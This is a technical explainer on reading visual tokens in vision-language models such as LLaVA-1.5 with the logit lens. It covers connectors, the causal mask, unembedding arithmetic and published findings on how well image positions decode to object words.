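# Reading visual tokens in vision-language models through the language decoder

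## How an image becomes positions in a language model's sequence

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many open models of this kind are built around an ordinary language model, which receives the image as a sequence of vectors placed among the vectors for the words of the prompt. The image vectors have the same length as the word vectors and pass through the same layers. A researcher can therefore compare the vector at an image position with the language model's vocabulary and get back a word such as "car" or "sky". Papers often report such words as what the model sees in that part of the picture. Whether that description is right depends a good deal on where the vectors come from and what they can contain.

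### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L), a language model (Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters) and a small network, called the connector, that joins them. The language model is called the decoder. It processes image and text positions together and generates the answer. The decoder has more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion version, according to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*.

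The encoder takes a square image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 along each side and 576 in all. Each patch holds 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours). The encoder maps these linearly to a vector of 1,024 numbers, adds a vector that marks the patch's place in the image, and passes the resulting vectors through its transformer layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 such layers. CLIP's developers had trained this network jointly with a text network so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors.

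Inside the encoder, attention (the operation that moves information between positions) runs in every direction, so the vector at the position of a wheel can already carry information about the rest of the car or the street. The encoder also has no vocabulary. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a vision transformer lacks the matrices a language model uses to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words. Words for an encoder vector therefore have to come from somewhere else, and the readouts in this report take them from the decoder.

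The connector receives 576 encoder vectors, one per patch, and applies the same two-layer network to each of them separately. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a configuration in which the input is a table of 576 by 1,024 numbers and the output is a table of 576 by 5,120, where 5,120 is the length of the decoder's word vectors. The 576 new vectors keep their order and enter the decoder's input sequence alongside the vectors for the text. Researchers call them visual tokens, although "token" usually means a piece of text from a fixed list.

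### Notation and the residual stream

The notation here follows Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*. The encoder's output for patch i is v_i, and the connector's output is

p_i = proj(v_i).

The vectors e_1, e_2 and so on are the rows of the decoder's input embedding matrix for the tokens of the text. With the image in front, the decoder's input is the sequence

[p_1, …, p_576, e_1, …, e_T].

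The decoder's state at position i after layer l is h_i^l. Layer 0 is the input, so h_i^0 = p_i at an image position. A "visual token" is the vector at an image position at the layer under discussion.

A decoder layer has an attention part, which collects information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each position alone. The layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds the two outputs to it:

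h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l,

where a_i^l is the output of attention and f_i^l the output of the feed-forward network. This running sum is the residual stream. Written out from the bottom, the state at an image position is

h_i^l = p_i + (a_i^1 + f_i^1) + … + (a_i^l + f_i^l).

The connector's vector, p_i, remains one term of the sum at every layer. In Vicuna-7B, the decoder's 32 layers add 64 more terms by the final state. A word read from a late layer may depend as much on these terms as on p_i. At the end of the prompt, the decoder uses its unembedding matrix to convert the final state into a score for each vocabulary token. The logit lens, the best-known readout, applies the same matrix at the image positions.

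### The causal mask and the order of image and question

A decoder that generates text from left to right must not use words it has yet to produce, so its attention has a causal mask. Attention at position i takes a weighted average over positions, with weights computed from a matching score for each pair of positions. Before the scores become weights, the mask adds 0 to the score of every position up to and including i, and minus infinity to the score of every later position, which gives the later positions a weight of exactly zero.

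The feed-forward part moves no information between positions, so after the first layer the state at position i depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to i. The same holds after every later layer, because each one combines only states from positions up to i. If the image comes before the question, the states of all 576 visual tokens at any given layer are therefore the same whether the user asks about the colour of the car or the number of people. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that the system can therefore compute the attention keys and values for the image once, store them, and reuse them for any text that follows. Text before the image, such as the general instruction that opens many prompts, can still affect the states at the image positions.

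Words decoded at image positions therefore cannot reflect the user's question when the image comes before it. The decoder may well select the parts of the image that matter for the question, but only at the text positions.

When the question comes before the image, the visual tokens can depend on it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared the states at the image positions under several prompts, at layer 18 of the decoder, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The image states were the same whether the question appeared only before the image or both before and after it (cosine 1.000), as expected, because the mask prevents image positions from attending to later text. Compared with the image shown alone, the mean similarity was 0.86 with the question first and 0.91 with the question last. The second figure should be 1 if the text before the image is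 the same, so the prompts presumably differed in some other way too, and the 0.86 may overstate the effect of the question itself.

*From Vision to Language* (2026) reports that this dependence also affects the output. When the text came before a video in the prompt, blocking attention from the video positions to the text shifted the model's preference between a correct caption and a false one. The researchers had to leave out one model, LLaVA-OneVision, because its chat template puts the video first whatever order the user chooses. What matters is the order the decoder receives, which can differ from the order in the user's message.

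The LLaVA design has no fixed order for the image and the question either. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) randomly placed the first question of each conversation before or after the image when they trained the original LLaVA.

Some newer models relax the causal mask within the image. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, lets each image position draw on all the others, earlier and later, but keeps the causal rule elsewhere, so a question after the image still cannot affect the visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts Gemma 3 with T5Gemma 2, which Google's researchers derived from it. T5Gemma 2 passes the image vectors and the whole prompt together through a stack of layers without a causal mask, so the visual tokens can depend on the question whether it comes before or after the image. A separate stack generates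 the answer, so it is doubtful whether the readout applies to T5Gemma 2.

### A vector with no vocabulary entry

At a text position, the layer-0 vector comes from a lookup. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and each token's number selects a row of the embedding matrix, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only 32,000 possible vectors. At an image position, the model uses the connector's output directly, without rounding it to the nearest row. That output can be any point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a slightly different image gives a slightly different point.

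Training does not pull these points towards the rows either. The training objective for LLaVA is the probability of the correct answer, token by token:

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | image, preceding text),

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the answer only. The connector's weights change in whatever direction makes the decoder more likely to produce the right caption or reply. No term of the loss measures the distance between p_i and a word, and none asks for a particular prediction at an image position. In the first of LLaVA's two training stages, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder fixed and trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They described the result as aligning image features with the decoder's word embeddings. What the loss enforces is weaker than this suggests, namely that the vectors work as input.

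Researchers call such an input vector a "soft prompt" because it affects a language model as a prompt would but corresponds to no string of text. Neo and colleagues go further and write that the connector's outputs have no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. The lack of a matching vocabulary entry isn't enough to establish this. A vector can lie between the rows of the embedding matrix and still be much closer to "car" than to "Tuesday", and only measurement can show whether it is.

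Feeding such vectors to a language model predates LLaVA by two years. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) trained an image encoder to supply input vectors to a language model whose weights stayed fixed. In the preferred version, a whole image took up only two positions, too few to match to places in the picture. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) kept the encoder fixed as well and trained only a single linear layer between the two networks. With CLIP as the encoder, this did about as well at captioning and answering questions as models with far more trained parts. Even an encoder trained without language conveyed coarse visual properties, though it often missed an object's exact category.

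The original LLaVA of April 2023 also had a linear connector, but its developers went on to fine-tune the decoder. LLaVA-1.5, released that October, used the two-layer network instead. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this change raised the score on MME, a benchmark of visual perception, only modestly, from 1,324 to 1,355. A very simple connector seems to be enough for much of the translation between image and language vectors.

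### Which models the readout fits

The readout requires access to a model's internal vectors, which in practice restricts outside researchers to models with published weights. It also requires image positions in the decoder's own sequence, which DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) lacks. Flamingo condenses each image into 64 vectors and adds new cross-attention layers between the layers of a fixed language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text positions and the keys and values come from the image vectors. The text sequence contains only a tag that marks where the image belongs. The 64 vectors never pass through the language model's layers, so they have no residual stream there. One can still decode the states at Flamingo's text positions, but this does not read the image vectors directly.

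Most of the open-weight models researchers might now use to try the readout have image positions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as entering the decoder's context like any other token embedding. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in the next version. As in Qwen2.5-VL, the connector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds further encoder features to the states at the image positions in the first three decoder layers, so the residual sum above needs an extra term for those layers.

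Qwen3.5 uses linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, in three out of four layers, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Its visual tokens are still part of the text sequence of a causal decoder. Gemma 3 pools its image patches before they reach the decoder, reducing them from 4,096 to 256 in the 4-billion-parameter version that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines.

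Plain adapters are also still in use. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 50 million parameters between the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 and two language models without vision, GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3. They did not change the weights of the encoder or the language models. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, nearly 15,000 times as many as the connector.

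Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five model sizes, of which all but the 12-billion-parameter one have a separate vision encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a single matrix maps the raw pixels of each 48 by 48 patch to an input vector, and the model adds information about the patch's coordinates. The readout can still be run on this model because the image positions are in the sequence. However, p_i contains information about only one patch and its location, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 it already contains information that many encoder layers have computed from the whole image. If a lens decodes "car" at that position in a later layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the decoder has therefore done all the recognising.

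Models with a discrete image vocabulary convert an image into codes from a fixed list, and each code has its own row in the embedding matrix, as a word does. The layer-0 vector at an image position therefore has a vocabulary entry, but that entry is an image code, not a word. If such a model also learns to generate images, its unembedding matrix is trained to predict the next image code at image positions. LLaVA is not trained to do this, so findings about LLaVA need to be retested on these models.

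## What the unembedding matrix computes at an image position

The logit lens takes the decoder's state at any position and layer and treats it as the last layer's output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. The lens has no parameters of its own and needs no training, because it reuses the part of the decoder that normally produces the next word.

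### From a state to a list of words

The decoder's final normalisation comes first. In Vicuna, the decoder of LLaVA-1.5, this is root-mean-square normalisation. It divides the state by the typical size of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d).

Here d is the number of coordinates in the state (4,096 in Vicuna-7B), g is the vector of gains, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

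The unembedding matrix W_U has one row, u_w, for each vocabulary token w. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised state:

z_w = u_w · norm(h_i^l).

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v).

Finally, the researcher sorts the tokens by score and reports the top one or the top few.

Descriptions of the method often omit the normalisation. Krojer and colleagues, for example, define the lens as the state multiplied by the unembedding matrix, as does *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026). Leaving out the normalisation changes the probabilities and, because the gains differ between coordinates, can also change the order of the words.

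After the last layer, at a text position, the model uses this exact computation to choose its next token. At an earlier layer, the result is hypothetical. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* describes it as the tokens the model would favour if it had to predict from that layer. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, while many middle layers already gave reasonable guesses at the next token. The decoded tokens rarely matched the input token at the same position.

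### A vocabulary of three words

A small example shows what the scores keep and what they lose. Suppose that a state has three coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, and all gains are 1. The unembedding rows are:

- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- spotted: (0.5, 0.9, 0)
- comma: (0.3, 0.2, 0)

For the state (2, 1, 0), the raw logits are 2 for "dog", 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for "spotted", and 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 for the comma. Changing the third coordinate from 0 to 5 leaves the raw logits the same, because every row has a zero there. The normalised logits shrink, because the state is longer and normalisation divides it by 3.16 instead of 1.29.

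| State | Raw logits (dog, spotted, comma) | Logits after normalisation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1.9, 0.8 | 1.55, 1.47, 0.62 | 43.1%, 39.9%, 17.0% |
| (2, 1, 5) | 2, 1.9, 0.8 | 0.63, 0.60, 0.25 | 37.7%, 36.5%, 25.8% |

The ranking is the same in both rows, but the probabilities are flatter in the second. A fall in the probability of "dog" between two layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the state contains less about dogs, because something unrelated may have grown. This effect doesn't change the ranks, but ranks don't show how close the probabilities are. In both rows "spotted" is within a few points of "dog", and a researcher who reports only the top word would leave it out.

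Some token also always ranks first after the softmax, whatever the state contains. For the state (0.01, 0, 5), "dog" ranks first with a probability of 33.4%, compared with 33.3% in a three-way tie. Nearly all of this state's magnitude is in the third coordinate, which has no effect on the probabilities. A single decoded word is therefore weak evidence unless we also know its margin, or how often the same word appears at positions where it makes no sense.

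The ranking stays the same here because root-mean-square normalisation divides all coordinates by the same number. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. There, the change from 0 to 5 lowers the first two coordinates, and the comma ranks above "dog". A change that doesn't affect the lens's ranking in one family of decoders may therefore affect it in another.

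### The full logit vector and the top few words

The toy example misleads in one respect: it has a direction that the unembedding cannot detect at all. Vicuna-7B has about 32,000 vocabulary tokens and a state of 4,096 numbers, so W_U has nearly eight times as many rows as columns. If the columns are linearly independent, as one would expect in a trained model, no direction is orthogonal to every row. One could then recover the normalised state from the logits by least squares:

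norm(h) = (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ W_Uᵀ z.

The normalisation discards the state's length but keeps its direction, up to the known gains. Softmax discards only a constant that all logits share. The full list of 32,000 scores may therefore preserve nearly all of the state's direction, except for components that change the logits too little to be distinguished from rounding error. Most of the information is lost when the researcher keeps five words and discards the other 31,995 scores.

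Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, calls a component of the state invisible if it is orthogonal to all the unembedding rows, and argues that small text models do most of their computation in such components. His models' unembedding matrices have 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, so the models probably have no strictly invisible components. Oskin passed the output of each attention and feed-forward part through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits, which is a little different from testing whether the output is orthogonal to the rows. For attention outputs, the angle was 75 to 96 degrees across all 12 layers. For feed-forward outputs, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers and reached about 55 degrees at the end. An angle near 90 degrees means that a part's contribution has little to do with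 the final answer, though it can still produce large logits for other words.

Oskin found that the final answer became the top-ranked word and stayed there from an average depth of 9.2 layers out of 12. For 39% of positions, this happened only in the last layer. Before that point, the top word is a poor guide to the final answer. These are single-author results on text models with 125 million parameters, and they may not carry over to a decoder with 7 billion.

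Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in vision-language models in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They gave models multiple-choice questions about images and examined the state at the last token of the prompt, a text position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a linear classifier trained on that state roughly matched the full model's accuracy from about layer 14, but the logit lens's accuracy rose only in later layers. In the layers between, the state already contained the answer in a simple linear form, although the top-scoring option did not yet reflect it. The right information may therefore be present even when the lens returns a wrong or useless word.

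### The training loss skips the image

At a text position, the logits can be read as predictions of the next token, because pre-training compared them with the token that followed. Almost every visual token is followed by another visual token, which has no vocabulary entry and so cannot serve as a target.

Visual instruction tuning computes its loss only on the answers, so it provides no training target at image positions. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025), which modifies LLaVA's design, explicitly excludes image positions, user and system text, and padding from its loss. The logits at an image position can take any value without directly affecting this kind of loss.

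The last image position normally has no target either, even though a text token follows it. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical training order as system prompt, image, instruction, answer. In that order, the token after the image belongs to the instruction, so a loss computed only on answers excludes it. The original LLaVA sometimes put the image after the question, but the text that opens the assistant's turn still came between the image and the answer.

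The last image position would have a training target if the training format put the caption directly after the image, or if the loss covered the question. The latter can happen unintentionally. In *Masking the user prompt/question for LLaVA loss computation*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user debugging LLaVA's loss reports that the code had not masked out the question. In either case, training would teach the last image position to predict the first token of the text that follows. The word decoded there would then reflect a trained prediction, unlike the words at the other 575 positions.

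The weights that produce the image logits are trained. The decoder applies the same layers, normalisation and unembedding matrix at every position, and training on text has shaped all of them. But training does not require these weights to produce a fitting word when applied to an image state.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki changed exactly this. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an extra term in the loss, computed from the logit lens itself. For an image with a cat inside a marked box, the term is

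mean over positions in the box of −log p(cat) + mean over positions outside it of −log(1 − p(cat)).

They gave it a weight of 0.5 and added it to the ordinary loss on the answer. For a position inside the box, the gradient with respect to the final state h is

Σ_j p_j u_j − u_cat,

if one ignores the normalisation, as their derivation does. Training moves the state against this gradient: towards the unembedding row for "cat" and away from the average of all rows, weighted by their current probabilities. In a model trained this way, a "cat" at an image position is an output that the loss has asked for. In standard LLaVA it is a by-product, and findings from one kind of model should not stand in for findings from the other.

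### The state after the last layer

If the loss excludes the outputs at image positions, the image can affect the answer only through attention. Layer l + 1 computes keys and values from the states h_i^l, and the text positions after the image use those values. After the last layer, L, there is no more attention, only the final normalisation and the unembedding, which process each position separately. The system uses their output only at the position where it generates the next token.

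The state h_i^L at an image position therefore does not affect the generated text, provided that some text comes between the image and the answer. Replacing this state with random numbers at all 576 positions would not change the answer. In Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, the state after layer 31 is the last one at an image position that can affect the answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the training signal that reaches most visual tokens through attention as weak. For the state after the last layer, the signal from the standard loss is exactly zero.

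After the last layer, the logit lens involves no approximation, because it computes the same logits the model would compute there. But at an image position, the model does not use those logits. The extra loss just described is also harder to interpret, because it applies only to the last layer, and the states it directly adjusts cannot affect the text. If it improves a model's answers, it must do so through the shared weights and the earlier states.

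Palacios and colleagues copied the image states unchanged past a window of five layers and stopped the text positions from attending to them within the window. Average performance over six vision-language benchmarks fell most with windows around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Windows at the end of the network made no difference, presumably because the text positions had already collected the information these benchmarks require. So the late layers, where Krojer and colleagues say the logit lens tends to work best, include some in which the image states have almost no effect on the answer.

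### Content and continuation

If the logit lens returns "dog" at a position whose patch shows a dog, the word may describe the content of the state, or it may be a continuation, the word the decoder would predict next if the sequence so far were text. In ordinary text the two often differ. At the word "hot" in "hot dog", the content is "hot" and the continuation is "dog". The logit lens is built for continuations, since the rows of the unembedding matrix were trained to score next tokens.

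The continuation reading can apply to images even though image positions have no training target. Krojer and colleagues found a clear case when they gave a model an image of rendered text (words drawn as pixels) and decoded the visual tokens in two ways. Their own method, which looks for the most similar states among words in real sentences, returned exactly the words in the picture. At the word "couch", the logit lens instead gave "so potato", and "potato" often follows "couch" in English. At other positions the lens correctly predicted the next word of the rendered text, as with "Tomato".

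The model in this example combined a CLIP encoder with the language model OLMo-7B. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector between them, so OLMo's weights never changed in response to an image. Its tendency to predict the next word must therefore come from training on text, and it persists when the input is a picture of text. The lens's output also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, which was trained without any language, the lens returned generic words such as "screenshot".

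A patch of a couch may decode as "couch" because the state represents a couch, or because a caption for the picture would soon use the word. Either way, the state must contain something about couches, so the match is decent evidence of that much. Photographs rarely distinguish between these two explanations. Rendered text is unusually informative because a word and its usual successor are different words, so we can check which of them the state decodes to.

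The distinction matters more when the word does not match. If a patch with the word "couch" on it decodes as "potato", a researcher who assumes that the decoded word describes the patch will conclude that the model has misread the picture or that the position is uninterpretable. Neither conclusion follows, because the state may represent "couch" perfectly well and already be predicting the next word. Scoring the lens by whether its words name something visible will undercount information in such cases. Krojer and colleagues also observe that a word with a larger logit is not necessarily more interpretable, so a high logit doesn't settle the matter either.

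### Why image positions decode to words at all

Neo and colleagues, who applied the lens to LLaVA-1.5, were surprised that it worked. They attribute its success in text models to next-token pre-training, which teaches the layers to refine a state step by step towards the unembedding row of the predicted token. LLaVA had no such training on images. Attention also multiplies an image state by learned matrices before adding anything to a text position, so the information in that state could take any form those matrices can convert.

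The explanation they propose comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. This work takes apart the feed-forward network in each layer. For an input state x, its output is a sum

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(x · k_i).

Each k_i is a fixed vector that works as a pattern detector, f is a simple non-linear function, and m_i is large when the state matches the pattern. Each v_i is a fixed vector that the layer adds to the state in proportion to the match. If one again leaves out the normalisation, adding m_i v_i multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token w by

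exp(u_w · m_i v_i).

A vector v_i therefore raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others in every context, and m_i determines how strongly. One can list the words whose scores v_i raises without running the model.

Geva and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and for WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten vectors per layer, and graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 top words of each. The top words for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In WikiLM, the students could assign 55.1% of the top words to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The random baselines show how readily people find a theme in a list of decoded words. However, the concepts in WikiLM's random lists were all groups of names. In GPT-2, the students marked 24.9% of the words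 from real vectors as semantic, compared with 4% of those from random vectors.

The same account suggests how an image position could decode to words. If the connector produces a vector that matches the detectors for text about dogs, the feed-forward layers will add the vectors that promote dog-related words, even if they were never trained to do so at that position. The residual stream keeps these additions unless a later layer cancels them, and after enough layers "dog" may become the highest-scoring word. On this account, early layers should decode poorly and later ones better, which is broadly what Neo and colleagues report.

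Two findings support this, though neither tests it directly. First, the logit lens returns readable words in the later layers of most of the models whose decoder weights Krojer and colleagues kept fixed, so the effect does not require fine-tuning the decoder on images. Second, image states seem to enter the decoder in a form that suits its middle layers. When Palacios and colleagues let the image states skip the first six layers, the models kept more than 90% of their performance, whereas performance on text-only tasks collapsed after the loss of only a few early layers. If image states already resemble processed text states, the later layers can treat both in much the same way.

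However, Geva and colleagues found single vectors much easier to interpret than a whole layer's output. Excluding function words and punctuation, the students could assign only 19.7% of a layer's top words to a concept in WikiLM, and 11.8% in GPT-2. The logit lens decodes a sum over many layers, which is even further removed from a single vector. Neo and colleagues decoded the states at image positions but did not examine which feed-forward vectors were active there, so their extension of the account to images remains a hypothesis.

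Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can fail even on text models, giving implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A transformer's middle layers don't have to use the same coordinate system as its output, and a model can compute the same answers either way. The lens's success with Vicuna therefore depends partly on Vicuna itself, and a poor result with another decoder may reflect the coordinates that decoder uses more than what it has extracted from the image.

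## What the logit lens finds at image positions

### How many positions name the object

Neo and colleagues conducted the founding study of the logit lens on visual tokens, although another group reported similar results at about the same time. They ran 170 photographs from COCO through LLaVA-1.5. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects and assigned each to a class such as "dog" or "chair". At every image position and layer, Neo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring vocabulary token, then counted how many of the positions covering an object decoded to the name of its class. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of these positions did.

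Neo and colleagues put the objects' size at about half the width and a third of the height of the image, which is 12 by 8, or 96 positions, in LLaVA's grid of 24 by 24 patches. On average, about 23 of these positions would give the class name. The best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, a count that presumably includes the decoder's input, because Vicuna-7B has 32 layers.

The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, gave 6.5% over 253 images, with the best layer at 25.1 of 29 on average. The gap between 23.7% and 6.5% is hard to interpret because the two models differ in size, vocabulary and training, and the numbers of images differ too. The positions also cover different amounts of the picture, because Qwen2-VL turns images of different resolutions into different numbers of visual tokens (Wang, Bai and colleagues, *Qwen2-VL*, 2024).

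Qwen2-VL did better than LLaVA in early layers, where some of its positions already matched the class name. Neo and colleagues suggest that its "cross-attention adapter" gives the decoder a better starting point than LLaVA's simple two-layer network. That description of the connector appears to be wrong, because two other papers describe it without cross-attention. *Prune Redundancy, Preserve Essence* (2026), which tests Qwen2-VL-7B, describes a lightweight multilayer perceptron that compresses each two-by-two group of neighbouring tokens into one, and *LLaVA-UHD v2* (2024) describes a simple linear layer that does the same merging. The early matches therefore need another explanation. Perhaps Qwen2-VL's training fitted the encoder and the decoder to each other more closely, though Neo and colleagues' data are not enough to test this.

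### Selection, synonyms and chance

Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the average percentage of correct positions. Suppose one image has 30% correct positions at layer 24 and 10% at layer 27, and a second image has the reverse. The average over best layers is 30%, but either layer alone averages 20%. Any fixed layer of LLaVA-1.5 would therefore average at most 23.7% on these images, and probably less. Choosing the best layer also requires knowing the right answer, which a researcher with an unlabelled image doesn't have.

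Other features of the count lower it. In a picture of someone in a patterned sweater, the lens gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", which Neo and colleagues read as the sweater and the diamonds and crosses on it. COCO has no class for sweaters, so none of these would count as a match. In a picture of a child in a go-kart, some positions gave "look" and "gaz" instead of "face". In another picture, the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" appeared. A strict count misses all of these, as well as every position where the class name ranks second. However, Neo and colleagues completed the word fragments with what they call an educated guess, and "diam" could also be the start of "diameter". People who have already seen the picture will tend to complete a fragment to fit it.

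Neither percentage has a chance baseline. A random choice from LLaVA's vocabulary would be right about once in 32,000 tries, which is too low a baseline because the lens returns some words more often than others. If it returned "person" at a quarter of all positions in every photograph, it would score 25% on every picture of a person, even though its output didn't depend on the image. A better baseline would be the rate of the same class word at positions outside the object, or at the same positions when the model processes a different photograph. Chance seems unlikely to account for most of the 23.7%, given how specific many of the decoded words are, but without a baseline we can't say how much it does account for.

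In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for video, applying the lens to models from the LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families on short clips of people handling everyday objects. The share of positions whose top word matched the object or action rose with depth, and it rose much more at positions on the object than at control positions. A general drift of all visual tokens towards common words therefore can't explain the rise. The rates are probably inflated, because the researchers kept only clips where the model answered correctly and then failed once the object was masked, and they counted any fragment of the target word as a match.

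The logit lens sometimes returns words that don't match what the image shows at that position. In a photograph of a bunch of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background positions, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced the visual tokens at those positions with an average vector, the model's description stayed the same and the lens still returned the numbers. The numbers therefore could not have come from the original vectors at those positions, so the decoder must have produced them, probably from information that attention brought in from elsewhere. Neo and colleagues suspect an artefact.

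### Readability from layer to layer

An average best layer of 25.7 implies that for many images the final layers gave fewer matches than some earlier layer. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another model that feeds image vectors to a language model, on 400 images from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a small hand-built test set. At each layer, they decoded the visual tokens into words and compared these with captions that people had written:

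recall = (caption words that appear among the decoded words) / (all caption words).

Recall rose from about 0.1 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32, then began to fall around layer 33. Wei and colleagues do not state the size of their models, but a fall at layer 33 requires a decoder with more than 32 layers, which suggests the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40. If so, the peak comes about four-fifths of the way through the decoder, much as it does in Neo and colleagues' data.

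The 0.39 is not comparable with the 23.7% because Neo and colleagues divide by the number of positions on the object, whereas recall divides by the number of words in the captions. If the decoded words are pooled across positions, a single position that returns "dog" is enough for "dog" to count. Recall also does not penalize wrong words, so a layer that returns 300 different words has more chances of a match than one that returns 20. Part of the rise and fall could therefore reflect the variety of the decoded words rather than their accuracy.

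Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to "output preparation", in which the last layers of the language model stop encoding the image and prepare the output. As evidence, they report that the average cosine similarity between image states and text states also drops near the end. Their explanation needs some amendment for image positions, because the model generates nothing there. At text positions, the last layers have to convert a representation of the text so far into a prediction of the next token, which is often a comma or an article. The same layers may well convert image states into similar predictions, even though those predictions are not used.

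Later layers are not necessarily more readable. The last few layers can add a large component in the direction of "the", which changes the top word even though the "dog" component is still there. A layer can also remove the "dog" component by adding its negative. We cannot tell from a falling readability curve whether the information was removed or only outweighed.

In Zhang and colleagues' video models, the match rate was low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones and then levelled off instead of falling. Their two 34-billion-parameter models showed a similar rise from about layer 40. They measured a single target word per clip, and a class name may stay readable in the last layers more often than the varied words of a caption.

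An average curve also hides differences between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) follows five randomly chosen visual tokens inside each of three marked objects. The tokens on a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For the tokens on a hat and a bowl, the object's name already ranked first in the earliest layers, while "red" and "glass" came later. Three objects are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the early layers can sometimes be read. If an object's name is there almost from the start, the decoder's layers can't have done much to build it, and the gradual refinement that Neo and colleagues describe does not apply to that object.

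In video, the words change over time as well as across layers. Zhang and colleagues followed one grid position from frame to frame while a person stood up. Words about sitting persisted after the person had begun to move, and words about standing replaced them only gradually. They take this as a sign that the models describe each frame separately and do not represent the change from sitting to standing. The lag could also occur because the models attend to earlier frames, or because a person who has just begun to get up still looks seated.

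### Commas, articles and a shared text subspace

Where the lens does not return an object's name, it often returns no content word. Krojer and colleagues report that it frequently gives punctuation, word fragments, unrelated Chinese tokens and characters that cannot be displayed. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that such tokens mask visual content that is still in the state. In their 11 example patches, taken from four pictures and decoded at layers 26 to 28, the top words originally included commas, "a", "in", "by" and "and". After they removed a few directions from the visual tokens, the top words included "bench", "doorway", "deck", "man" and "refrigerator".

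To find these directions, they took captions from training data, computed vectors for the caption tokens and ran a principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. If m is the mean of the caption vectors and b_1, …, b_k are the first k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new state is

h′ = h − Σ_i c_i b_i, with c_i = (h − m) · b_i.

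In their fine-tuning experiments, k was 2. The leading directions were nearly the same for every text collection they tried, so they regard these directions as a general property of text. That seems plausible, because articles and prepositions make up a large share of the words in any caption, and the difference between those and nouns is a likely source of variation.

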